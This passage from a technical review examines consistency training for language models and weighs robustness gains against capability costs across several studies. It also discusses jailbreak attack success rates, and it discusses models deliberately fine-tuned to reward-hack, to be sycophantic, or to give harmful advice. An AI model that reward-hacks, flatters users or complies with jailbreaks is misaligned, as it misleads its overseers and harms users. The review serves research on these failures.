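They also measured MMLU after jailbreak training, but only to compare BCT with training on an older model's responses. Gemini scored 85.4% after BCT. If this test was the same as the one in the sycophancy experiment, where the original Gemini scored 90.3%, jailbreak training lowered its score by about five points. The scores of the two Gemma models in that comparison did not drop.

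#### A control without an invariance objective

Gautam and colleagues used consistency training to try to keep Gemma 3 27B calm when its answers were repeatedly rejected. After up to 20 rejections in a row, the original model often writes as though in distress. The researchers also trained a control model, which most of these comparisons lack, on 1,868 ordinary instructions from the public Alpaca dataset, with no invariance objective.

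A Gemini model scored each response for frustration from 0 to 10. The table gives the share of responses at turn 20 that scored 5 or more, and results on MMLU (1,000 questions) and on a sycophancy test that measures how often the tested model agrees with a user's stated views.

| % | Frustrated, open-ended requests | Frustrated, maths puzzles | MMLU | Agrees with the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.4 | 89.3 | 78.6 | 90.7 |
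| Ordinary instructions | 78.4 | 46.7 | 74.8 | 94.6 |
| BCT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 77.5 | 94.3 |
| ACT | 89.6 | 86.7 | 74.9 | 94.1 |
| AttCT | 84.8 | 90.7 | 74.3 | 94.2 |
| MLPCT | 88.8 | 94.7 | 74.5 | 93.8 |

BCT removed the behaviour completely, while the three hidden-state methods (ACT, AttCT and MLPCT) made it worse in five of six cases. Gautam and colleagues' explanation is convincing. The hidden-state methods need matching text in the clean and wrapped prompts, but here most of the wrapped prompt is a conversation that the clean prompt doesn't contain. BCT only needs a calm response for the model to copy.

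The hidden-state methods also lowered MMLU scores by about four points. With 1,000 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the drop is probably real. The control's score fell by 3.8 points, however, so fine-tuning itself may explain the whole loss. Fine-tuning may also explain the rise in sycophancy. Every trained version agreed with users about three or four points more often than the original did, and the control showed the largest increase.

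The control is an imperfect match because it trained the model to reproduce Alpaca's ready-made responses, which ACT and MLPCT did not, so similar drops in score could have different causes. BCT mixed in an equal amount of Alpaca data and lost only 1.1 points. A clean-prompt control, like the one used for effective rank, would be a better comparison.

#### Contradictions in the capability results

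Gautam and colleagues describe these losses as smaller than they were. They write that all five trained versions stayed within 3 points of 78.6% on MMLU, but four of them fell by 3.7 to 4.3 points. They also say that every model in their sycophancy and jailbreak experiments stayed within 0.02% of its original performance, but their results include changes of up to 1.6 points. The claim fits those results only if "0.02%" means 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is two percentage points.

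Some of the unchanged scores are suspicious too. In one test the researchers gave five models 1,500 questions on arithmetic, common sense and factual accuracy. Each Gemma model had the same score, to three decimal places, before training and after all eight combinations of four methods and two training tasks. At that precision, no version can have gained or lost more than one correct answer. Yet several of the methods drastically changed these models' answers to sycophantic questions, and their MMLU scores moved by up to 1.5 points. Perhaps the test accidentally ran the original models with the adapters switched off. The Llama and Qwen scores varied by up to 1.3 points and are better evidence that the losses were small.

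#### A regression with almost no training signal

The largest drop that Gautam and colleagues report comes from an experiment in which ACT gave the model practically nothing to learn. The attacks supply the opening words of the model's reply. ACT compares hidden states within the prompt, and these words can't change those states because attention only carries information forward. ACT's loss therefore starts at essentially zero.

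ACT lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on what the paper labels as MMLU from 0.594 to 0.506, while BCT and AttCT left it at 0.586. ACT also gave no useful protection against the attacks, which raised the rate at which Llama complied with harmful requests by 52 points before training and 50 points after it. For Gemma 3 27B, the increase grew from 36 points before training to 80 after it.

The optimiser, which turns gradients into weight updates, may have caused the fall. AdamW, which Gautam and colleagues used in the frustration experiment, scales its steps by the recent size of the gradients, so it can take sizeable steps in meaningless directions even when the gradients contain only rounding errors. This explanation is a guess. The score is also uncertain, because the caption attributes it to G-eval, a method in which a language model grades text, while the paper describes a different set of test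 questions. If the fall is real, it reflects training with a useless loss, so it doesn't show what happens to a model that has learned to ignore a wrapper.

### Side effects on other safety behaviour

Making a model more robust to one kind of pressure can make it less robust to another. Training Gemma 3 27B with BCT to stay calm under rejection increased the influence of arguments for wrong answers in test prompts by 14.4 points. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to engage politely with other views when it should have disagreed. When they instead trained the same model against sycophancy with MLPCT, its average frustration score on maths puzzles rose from 4.5 to 5.9.

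An average over several models can hide a loss of this kind. AttCT training against jailbreaks lowered the average success rate of attacks on ClearHarm from 35% to 27% across five models. For the two Gemma models the rate fell by more than half. But Qwen3-4B, which had refused nearly everything, became much easier to attack:

| Successful attacks on Qwen3-4B, % | Before | After AttCT |
|---|---|---|
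| ClearHarm | 6 | 27 |
| JailbreakBench | 2 | 22 |
| WildJailbreak | 5 | 25 |

With 100 requests in each set, these rises are far too large to be chance. Each training example had to be a request that the model refused in plain form but answered in wrapped form. Qwen3-4B had only 65 of these, compared with 137 to 175 for the other models. Training on the same examples with BCT or MLPCT changed Qwen3-4B's results by at most five points, so the small dataset can't fully explain the rises.

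The paper's most striking claim about side effects is unusable as it stands. Training Gemma 3 27B with BCT to stay calm moves a ClearHarm figure from 0.49 to 0.87, but this figure is listed as an attack success rate in one table and a refusal rate in another. The training made the model either much easier to jailbreak or much safer, depending on which label is correct.

The paper also explains both results, saying in one place that the model has learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is harmful when it should refuse, and in another that BCT has improved its refusals. The original model's figure can't show which is right, since an attack success rate of 0.49 would mean a refusal rate of 0.51. Someone would have to check the responses to find out.

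### Models that start out misaligned

BCT and ACT rely on the original model behaving well on clean prompts. Africa and Mani tested what happens when it doesn't. They fine-tuned seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to produce 108 flawed models, each with one of four faults. Some were trained to exploit flaws in how a task is graded (reward hacking). Others were trained to give risky financial advice, and this training can lead to harmful behaviour on unrelated subjects (emergent misalignment). A third group was trained to confirm users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems (sycophancy), and a fourth to associate the word "ambiance" in restaurant reviews with a good rating (a spurious correlation).

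They then applied seven kinds of consistency training and measured each fault again. In five of them, the model writes its own training responses, for example by keeping the most confident of three attempts or by drafting an answer and improving it. The other two are ACT and BCT, with 20 runs for each fault.

| | ACT: runs in which the fault decreased | ACT: average change, points | BCT: runs in which the fault decreased | BCT: average change, points |
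|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 100% | −55.2 | 95% | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 95% | −17.2 | 95% | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 30% | +9.5 | 70% | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 10% | +18.8 | 35% | +10.0 |

Taking all the methods together, reward hacking decreased in 63% of runs and emergent misalignment in 72%, but sycophancy decreased in only 25%. The results for spurious correlations were evenly split. (The paper gives a total of 602 runs, but its counts for the four faults add up to 682. It seems to have counted 80 runs for ACT and BCT where the table implies 160.)

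The rise in sycophancy seems to contradict Irpan and colleagues, who found that both methods reduce it. Africa and Mani point out that Irpan and colleagues started with ordinary models, whose responses to clean prompts are rarely sycophantic. Africa and Mani's models were already sycophantic, so the training targets often were too. BCT would then be repeating the original model's mistakes.

But their example of a training pair doesn't fit that explanation well. The clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21 and contains no answer from the user, so the model has nothing to agree with. The wrapped prompt is a different text, in which the user proposes 14 and asks whether that's right. ACT compares hidden states only where two prompts end in the same way, and these two have almost no ending in common. Perhaps ACT was comparing little more than the markers that close the user's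 message. If so, the 18.8-point rise may reflect this set-up more than ACT in general.

The pairs for emergent misalignment have another problem. The clean prompt asks what to do with a small emergency fund, and the wrapped prompt adds that the user is willing to take significant risks for higher returns. A good adviser would take that into account. Training the model to ignore it reduced the harmful advice, but may also have made the model too insensitive to how much risk people want to take.

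#### Why some faults shrink and others grow

Africa and Mani first considered whether selection, or keeping the highest-scoring of several responses, causes the misalignment. They proved that selection increases misalignment if higher-scoring responses are more often misaligned, and decreases it if they are less often misaligned. The increase grows with the number of responses to choose from. When they measured the relationship between score and misalignment, it was mostly flat. In one case, the share of misaligned responses stayed between 47% and 56% across all score levels. Methods that normally choose among several responses also worked about as well when they generated just one, so selection can't be the main cause.

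They concluded that the main cause is that the responses a method produces for training differ, as a whole, from what the model would normally write. To test this, they trained models on a single response of their own to each prompt, without selecting among responses or requiring agreement between prompts. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points on average and emergent misalignment by 0.8, while sycophancy hardly changed (−0.7). Two of the methods that select or revise responses increased sycophancy by 4.2 and 7.8 points. So training on the model's own text may be enough to reduce some faults, while selection and revision seem to increase sycophancy.

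This account fits those methods better than it fits ACT and BCT. ACT and BCT each reduced reward hacking by about seven times as much as the control did, and ACT doesn't train on responses.

Africa and Mani also suggest that consistency training weakens brittle behaviour and strengthens behaviour that stays the same across prompts. They found that responses from an 8B and a 70B model differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Sycophantic responses followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, whereas the reward hacks varied widely. These results fit their suggestion, but two faults are too few to establish a rule.

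Ordinary post-training seems to protect against the rise in sycophancy. In Llama 3.1, consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base models, which had received only pretraining before the researchers added the fault. The average change was −0.2 points in the models already trained to follow instructions and human preferences.

After consistency training, the flawed models complied more with harmful requests in 489 of 494 runs, as measured by StrongREJECT, which scores compliance from 0 to 1. Their average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, which is still low, but the increase is too consistent to be chance. Running StrongREJECT on the models trained on single responses of their own would show whether consistency training itself weakened the refusals or whether any further fine-tuning would have done so.

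## Weighing the costs against the robustness gained

A method that lowers accuracy by two points may still be worth using if it makes a model's answers depend much less on wording. Judging this requires measuring both the drop in accuracy and the gain in robustness on the same trained model.

One way to weigh accuracy against robustness is to plot each trained model on a graph, with one measure on each axis, and find the performance–robustness frontier, which consists of the models that no other model dominates. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. Suppose three models have accuracies of 80%, 78% and 77%, and change their answers between wordings 10%, 4% and 6% of the time, respectively. The second model dominates the third, but neither of the first two is dominated, so they form the frontier. The choice between them depends on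 how much accuracy the extra consistency is worth.

Consistency across paraphrases and accuracy have to be measured separately, because neither reliably predicts the other. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compares many models on paraphrased benchmark questions. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.51), while among larger models they tended to be more accurate (+0.79).

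### A controlled comparison

The most controlled comparison comes from Sadrieh's master's thesis. Sadrieh trained two small models (Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B) in full and two 8B models (Llama 3.1 and Qwen3) with LoRA adapters. The models were trained on 48 datasets and tested on the 11 T0 datasets that Zhou and colleagues had used to test swarm distillation. No test task appeared in training. The models wrote free-form answers, scored from 0 to 1 by Rouge-L, which measures the longest sequence of words shared with the reference answer.

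To measure robustness, Sadrieh looked at each example separately. If $s_{j,l}$ is the score on example *j* under template *l*, and $\bar s_j$ is the average over all *k* templates, the per-example variance is

$$v_j=\frac1k\sum_{l=1}^{k}\big(s_{j,l}-\bar s_j\big)^2 .$$

An example that a model gets right under eight of ten templates has a variance $v_j$ of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16; the maximum possible is 0.25. The reported figure is the average of $v_j$ over the solvable examples, meaning those that score at least 0.375 under at least one template.

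The more common measure, the gap between the best and worst templates, misses much of the variation within single examples, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Sadrieh found that about 54% of the average gap within single examples disappears when one compares whole templates.

The simplest method in the comparison was ordinary training on mixed paraphrases, with examples and templates shuffled together. Other methods trained on one template at a time or put all the wordings of an example in one batch. PPCL and CoIN added their invariance objectives to ordinary training.

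Sadrieh also introduced gradient merging. A gradient specifies how training would change each weight, and ordinary training averages the gradients from different prompt templates. In Llama 3.2 1B, the gradients from at least two templates had opposite signs on 57% of the weights, and averaging cancelled about a fifth of the gradients' size. Prompt-TIES discards the smallest 20% of each template's gradients, picks the sign with the larger total for each weight, and averages only the gradients with that sign. Gradients of +3, +1 and −2 have a plain average of 0.67, but Prompt-TIES would give 2. Prompt-DARE instead discards 20% at random and scales up the rest.

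The table gives average Rouge-L, multiplied by 100, followed by per-example variance.

| | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 0.6B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First template only | 48.1 / 0.149 | 63.8 / 0.036 | 52.1 / 0.133 | 58.5 / 0.033 |
| Mixed paraphrases | 52.2 / 0.114 | 65.8 / 0.031 | 54.8 / 0.124 | 59.9 / 0.033 |
| One template at a time | 54.0 / 0.115 | 64.9 / 0.029 | 53.9 / 0.124 | 58.0 / 0.033 |
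| All wordings in one batch | 50.4 / 0.119 | 64.0 / 0.034 | 54.7 / 0.111 | 56.1 / 0.034 |
| PPCL | 52.1 / 0.124 | 65.5 / 0.022 | 51.1 / 0.143 | 56.9 / 0.036 |
| CoIN | 51.0 / 0.119 | 64.3 / 0.035 | 54.5 / 0.130 | 59.4 / 0.030 |
| Prompt-TIES | 50.0 / 0.067 | 64.3 / 0.026 | 54.1 / 0.056 | 55.0 / 0.034 |
| Prompt-DARE | 48.1 / 0.063 | 63.7 / 0.029 | 54.0 / 0.056 | 54.6 / 0.033 |

Mixed paraphrases had the highest average on three of the four models, but by only 0.1 to 0.5 points. Gradient merging roughly halved per-example variance on the two small models, but it scored two to four points lower than mixed paraphrases on Llama 1B. On Qwen 0.6B it scored less than one point lower, although Sadrieh describes merging in the text as the most accurate method there.

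PPCL did well only on Llama 8B, and Sadrieh overstates that result too, claiming in the thesis that PPCL led on every measure. Its score on the best template was the lowest of all the methods, at 71.8 against 74.3 for mixed paraphrases. Its score on the worst template was the highest, at 56.3 against 52.3. PPCL therefore narrowed the gap between templates partly by lowering the best score, so users who already had a good wording got slightly worse results.

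Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, repeated much of the comparison and came to favour one template at a time over mixed paraphrases. With nearly the same templates, their scores for mixed paraphrases differ from the thesis by 0.1 to 6.4 points, which is often more than the difference between methods. On Llama 8B, mixed paraphrases raised the worst-template score in the thesis but lowered it in the later paper, from 51.9 to 45.8.

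The evidence that varied wordings help the small models is stronger. Training on several templates takes more steps than training on one, so Sadrieh and Štefánik also trained on a single template for five passes through the data. This raised Llama 1B's average from 47.9 to 49.4 and Qwen 0.6B's from 51.4 to 51.9, whereas training on mixed paraphrases brought them to 53.1 and 55.4. Even so, the gap between the best and worst templates remained at 40–57% of the average score.

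### Ranking answers and writing them

The T0 datasets were designed for a different test, in which the model ranks a given list of answers by probability. This can hide sensitivity to wording. Suppose that under one wording a model starts its reply with "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. Under another, it starts with "That" 90% of the time, "yes" 6% and "no" 3%. Ranking compares only "yes" and "no", so the top answer is "yes" both times, but a user would usually get "yes" under the first wording and something like "That depends" under the second.

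Sadrieh scored the same trained models both ways. These are the results for mixed paraphrases:

| | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 0.6B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best–worst gap, writing (points) | 31.4 | 22.0 | 19.6 | 28.3 |
| Best–worst gap, ranking (points) | 16.5 | 19.2 | 11.3 | 7.0 |
| Per-example variance, writing | 0.114 | 0.031 | 0.124 | 0.033 |
| Per-example variance, ranking | 0.165 | 0.154 | 0.064 | 0.057 |

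Ranking narrowed the gap between templates on every model, and by three quarters on Qwen 8B. Every method's ranking accuracy there was about 50%, so none of the training changed it much. That describes the result more accurately than Sadrieh's view that ranking accuracy had reached a ceiling.

### Whether merging really halved the variance

The last two rows of the table are harder to explain. If ranking hides sensitivity, it should lower per-example variance, but ranking raised that variance on three of the four models. When the models wrote their answers, Qwen 8B had a larger gap between templates than Qwen 0.6B but less than a third of the variance. Under ranking, the two sizes of each model had similar variances.

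The halving attributed to gradient merging is doubtful for similar reasons. Compared with mixed paraphrases, Prompt-TIES reduced variance under ranking by only 8% on Llama 1B and 2% on Qwen 0.6B. The next table shows Llama 1B's results with and without merging on new examples from the training tasks. Output divergence is the JS divergence between wordings at the first token of the answer.

| | Worst template | Average | Best template | Output divergence | Per-example variance |
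|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wordings in one batch | 62.9 | 67.8 | 70.0 | 0.026 | 0.030 |
| The same with Prompt-TIES | 63.2 | 67.9 | 70.1 | 0.026 | 0.015 |

Everything except the variance is nearly identical. It would be strange for a model to become twice as consistent on individual examples while its outputs diverged as much as before.

One possible cause of the low variance in both the merged models and the 8B models is that the evaluation software averaged scores from different examples across processors before it computed the variance. Averaging two independent scores halves their variance, and averaging four cuts it to a quarter, but neither changes a template's average score. Sadrieh trained the 8B models on four processors and the small ones normally on one. Merging needs extra memory, so those runs may have used two. This explanation is speculative, but Sadrieh has published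 the trained models, so someone could recompute the variance from their answers.

Sadrieh also compared individual answers on the six examples where the mixed-paraphrase model's answers varied most. That model gave divided answers on all six, whereas Prompt-TIES gave the same answer under every template on four, though one of those answers was wrong. Because the examples were chosen this way, almost any other model would have looked more consistent on them.

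### Why the invariance losses did not help more

On new examples from the training tasks, PPCL gave the lowest output divergence of any method on both Llama models, but most of the reduction came from training on varied templates. On Llama 1B, divergence was 0.109 after training on one template, 0.026 after training on all templates together, and 0.024 after adding PPCL's penalty. On unseen tasks, divergence was higher with the penalty (0.088) than without it (0.081).

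Training on the same batches, with all the wordings together but no penalty, is a natural control for PPCL. Compared with this control, PPCL scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on three models and 3.6 points lower on Qwen 0.6B. Its variance was a third lower on Llama 8B and higher on the other three models.

PPCL and the control also used different learning rates. PPCL's was twice the control's on Llama 8B, where PPCL did best, and a third of the control's on Qwen 0.6B, where it did worst. The difference in learning rates, rather than the penalty, may therefore explain both results.

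CoIN taught models to separate different examples, but mainly at a point where this was little use. During training, it compares hidden states at the last token of the correct answer, which the model receives as input. At that token, the difference in cosine similarity between matching and non-matching examples was 0.74 to 0.79 with CoIN and at most 0.06 with any other method. At the last token of the prompt, before any answer, CoIN's advantage was small on the Qwen models and absent on the Llama models. CoIN's training groups always pair examples that have different answers, so a model can probably tell them apart by encoding the answer it has just read.

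Sadrieh then moved the comparison to the last token of the prompt. Separation there rose to 0.61 on both small models, but the average score fell by 0.4 points on Llama 1B and 4.4 on Qwen 0.6B, and variance did not improve. Better-separated hidden states were evidently not enough to make these models more robust.

### Changing the dose

A single setting can't show how a cost grows with the pressure towards invariance. Sadrieh and Štefánik varied the weight of PPCL's penalty on Qwen 0.6B:

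| Weight of the penalty | Worst template | Average | Best template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 34.9 | 50.9 | 63.9 |
| 1 | 35.9 | 50.9 | 63.9 |
| 10 | 36.7 | 49.5 | 63.1 |
| 100 | 11.0 | 35.3 | 45.2 |

Raising the penalty weight from 1 to 10 raises the worst template's score by 0.8 points but lowers the average by 1.4. At 100 the model is worse in every respect, including robustness, since the gap between its best and worst templates widens from 26 points to 34. The scores alone don't show whether its answers had collapsed or the penalty had outweighed the task loss.

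Gautam and colleagues ran the opposite experiment with AttCT, their attention-matching method. They alternated AttCT training with a second loss, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{current}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})$, computed on ordinary conversations or instructions to keep the model close to its original behaviour. They tried three mixing ratios on Gemma-3-4B and measured bias, or how much a user's wrong suggestion sways the model's answers.

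| Mixing ratio | Reduction in bias on MMLU questions | Remaining bias on held-out prompts | Agreement with users' stated views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 0.023 | 76.6% |
| 0.1 | 97% | 0.102 | 83.6% |
| 10 | 56% | 0.279 | 89.0% |

The drop from 99% to 97% is no larger than the differences between settings that should hardly matter, such as how the loss weights the layers. The result is clearer on the held-out prompts, where even the small dose more than quadrupled the remaining bias. At the large dose, almost half the original bias on MMLU questions remained.

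The benefit of the second loss is unknown. Gautam and colleagues added it because AttCT seemed to make the model incoherent, but they later traced the incoherence to an unrelated bug. Once the bug was fixed, there was no known damage for the second loss to repair, and the ablation does not include a capability score at each ratio. It therefore shows the drawback of holding the model near its original behaviour but no benefit. A useful ablation would measure knowledge, instruction-following and sensitivity to changes of meaning at every ratio.

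### Other studies that report gain and cost

Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, reports accuracy and consistency side by side for three small models. Choi had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each paraphrase multiple-choice questions, which gave three wordings of every question. Fine-tuning then taught the models to restate the question, write a paraphrase of it and check that the answer stayed the same. The consistency measure, XParaCon, starts from the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the three wordings of a question:

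$$\text{XParaCon}=-\log_2\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{SD}_i\Big).$$

Each extra point means that the average standard deviation has halved. The table converts the scores back to standard deviations, in percentage points.

| Before → after | General knowledge: accuracy, % | General knowledge: SD | Maths: accuracy, % | Maths: SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1 → 79.8 | 22.0 → 16.2 | 73.8 → 68.5 | 26.4 → 20.1 |
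| Mistral-7B | 69.7 → 73.5 | 15.8 → 13.8 | 34.4 → 40.5 | 15.1 → 16.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.2 → 82.1 | 13.9 → 13.2 | 94.2 → 95.1 | 4.5 → 3.5 |

Four of the six pairs improved in both accuracy and consistency. In maths, Llama became more consistent but lost 5.3 points of accuracy, which Choi calls a minor decline and a possible trade-off. The fall is probably not due to chance, since the test had 1,071 questions. Mistral became more accurate in maths but slightly less consistent. The lost consistency may be harmless, because consistency can fall when a model starts to get some wordings of a question right.

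Llama's gain in consistency is inflated because Choi used Llama to select the questions, keeping only those it answered reliably under one or two of the three wordings. Almost any change to the model would have made it look more consistent on those questions. The study also has no control model trained on the same questions without paraphrases, so training on the questions alone could explain some of the gains in accuracy.

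The harm is harder to detect when answers are long and there is no single reference answer. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) describes reinforcement learning that rewards a model for giving similar answers to paraphrased prompts. The method adds an accuracy reward for questions with short answers but can omit it when answers are long. Without it, similar answers earn the same reward whether they are right or wrong. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* adds a reward for informative responses and a KL penalty meant to stop the model drifting towards generic ones. Its consistency reward compares how much information two responses contain, so two equally detailed responses could contradict each other and still score well.

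The next table shows what the main studies of paraphrase training measured. The robot study by Li, Tan and colleagues comes closest to a full account.

| | Robustness to wording | Performance on the same tasks | Response to a changed meaning | Tasks where form matters | Control for the training itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadrieh | Yes | Yes | No | No | Same batches without the penalty |
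| Sadrieh and Štefánik | Yes | Yes | No | No | One template, similar number of steps |
| Hejabi and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Choi | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Li, Tan and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Whole instruction swapped | No | Same demonstrations, original instructions |

Judged on the first two columns alone, the majority-vote training of Hejabi and colleagues shows no tradeoff. It raised Qwen's average F1, cut the standard deviation across wordings by 3.3 points, and improved results on wordings left out of training. But all their tests are classification tasks with fixed labels, and none checks whether a small change of meaning still changes the answer.

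### A worked account

An invented example shows how much the missing columns can matter. A company fine-tunes a customer-service model with a strong invariance objective (model A) and on mixed paraphrases (model B). It also gives a control the same amount of fine-tuning on the original wordings only. Of the requests the company receives, 70% are ordinary questions, 20% depend on a detail such as "not" or a number, and 10% depend on form, such as a request to proofread a letter.

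| % | Original | Control | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions: answer changes with wording | 20 | 19 | 3 | 9 |
| Ordinary questions: correct | 80 | 82 | 90 | 86 |
| Requests that turn on a detail: correct | 70 | 69 | 50 | 72 |
| Requests that depend on form: correct | 75 | 70 | 45 | 69 |
| All requests: correct | 77.5 | 78.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 |

A study that tested only ordinary questions would report just the first two rows, where model A is both more accurate and more consistent than model B. Over all requests, though, model A scores 0.7 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.1 × 45 = 77.5, no better than the original, because its losses on the other requests cancel its ten-point gain on ordinary questions. Model B gains four points overall.

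Model B scores six points lower than the original model on requests that depend on form, and the control lost five points on the same requests. Nearly all of model B's loss therefore comes from fine-tuning itself, not from learning to ignore wording, and adding some proofreading examples to the training data might repair it. Model A lost 30 points, 25 more than the control. Judging by the control, fine-tuning also accounts for two of the points that each model gained on ordinary questions.

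Which model is better depends on what people ask. Model A leads by 4 points on ordinary questions and trails by 22 and 24 points on the other two kinds. If those two kinds keep their two-to-one ratio, the average deficit is 22.7 points. With *s* as their combined share of all requests, model A is better when

$$4(1-s)>22.7\,s,\qquad\text{that is, when } s<0.15 .$$

A company that only answers questions about opening hours should therefore choose model A. If a mistake about a detail does three times as much harm as any other mistake, the threshold falls from 15% of requests to about 7%.
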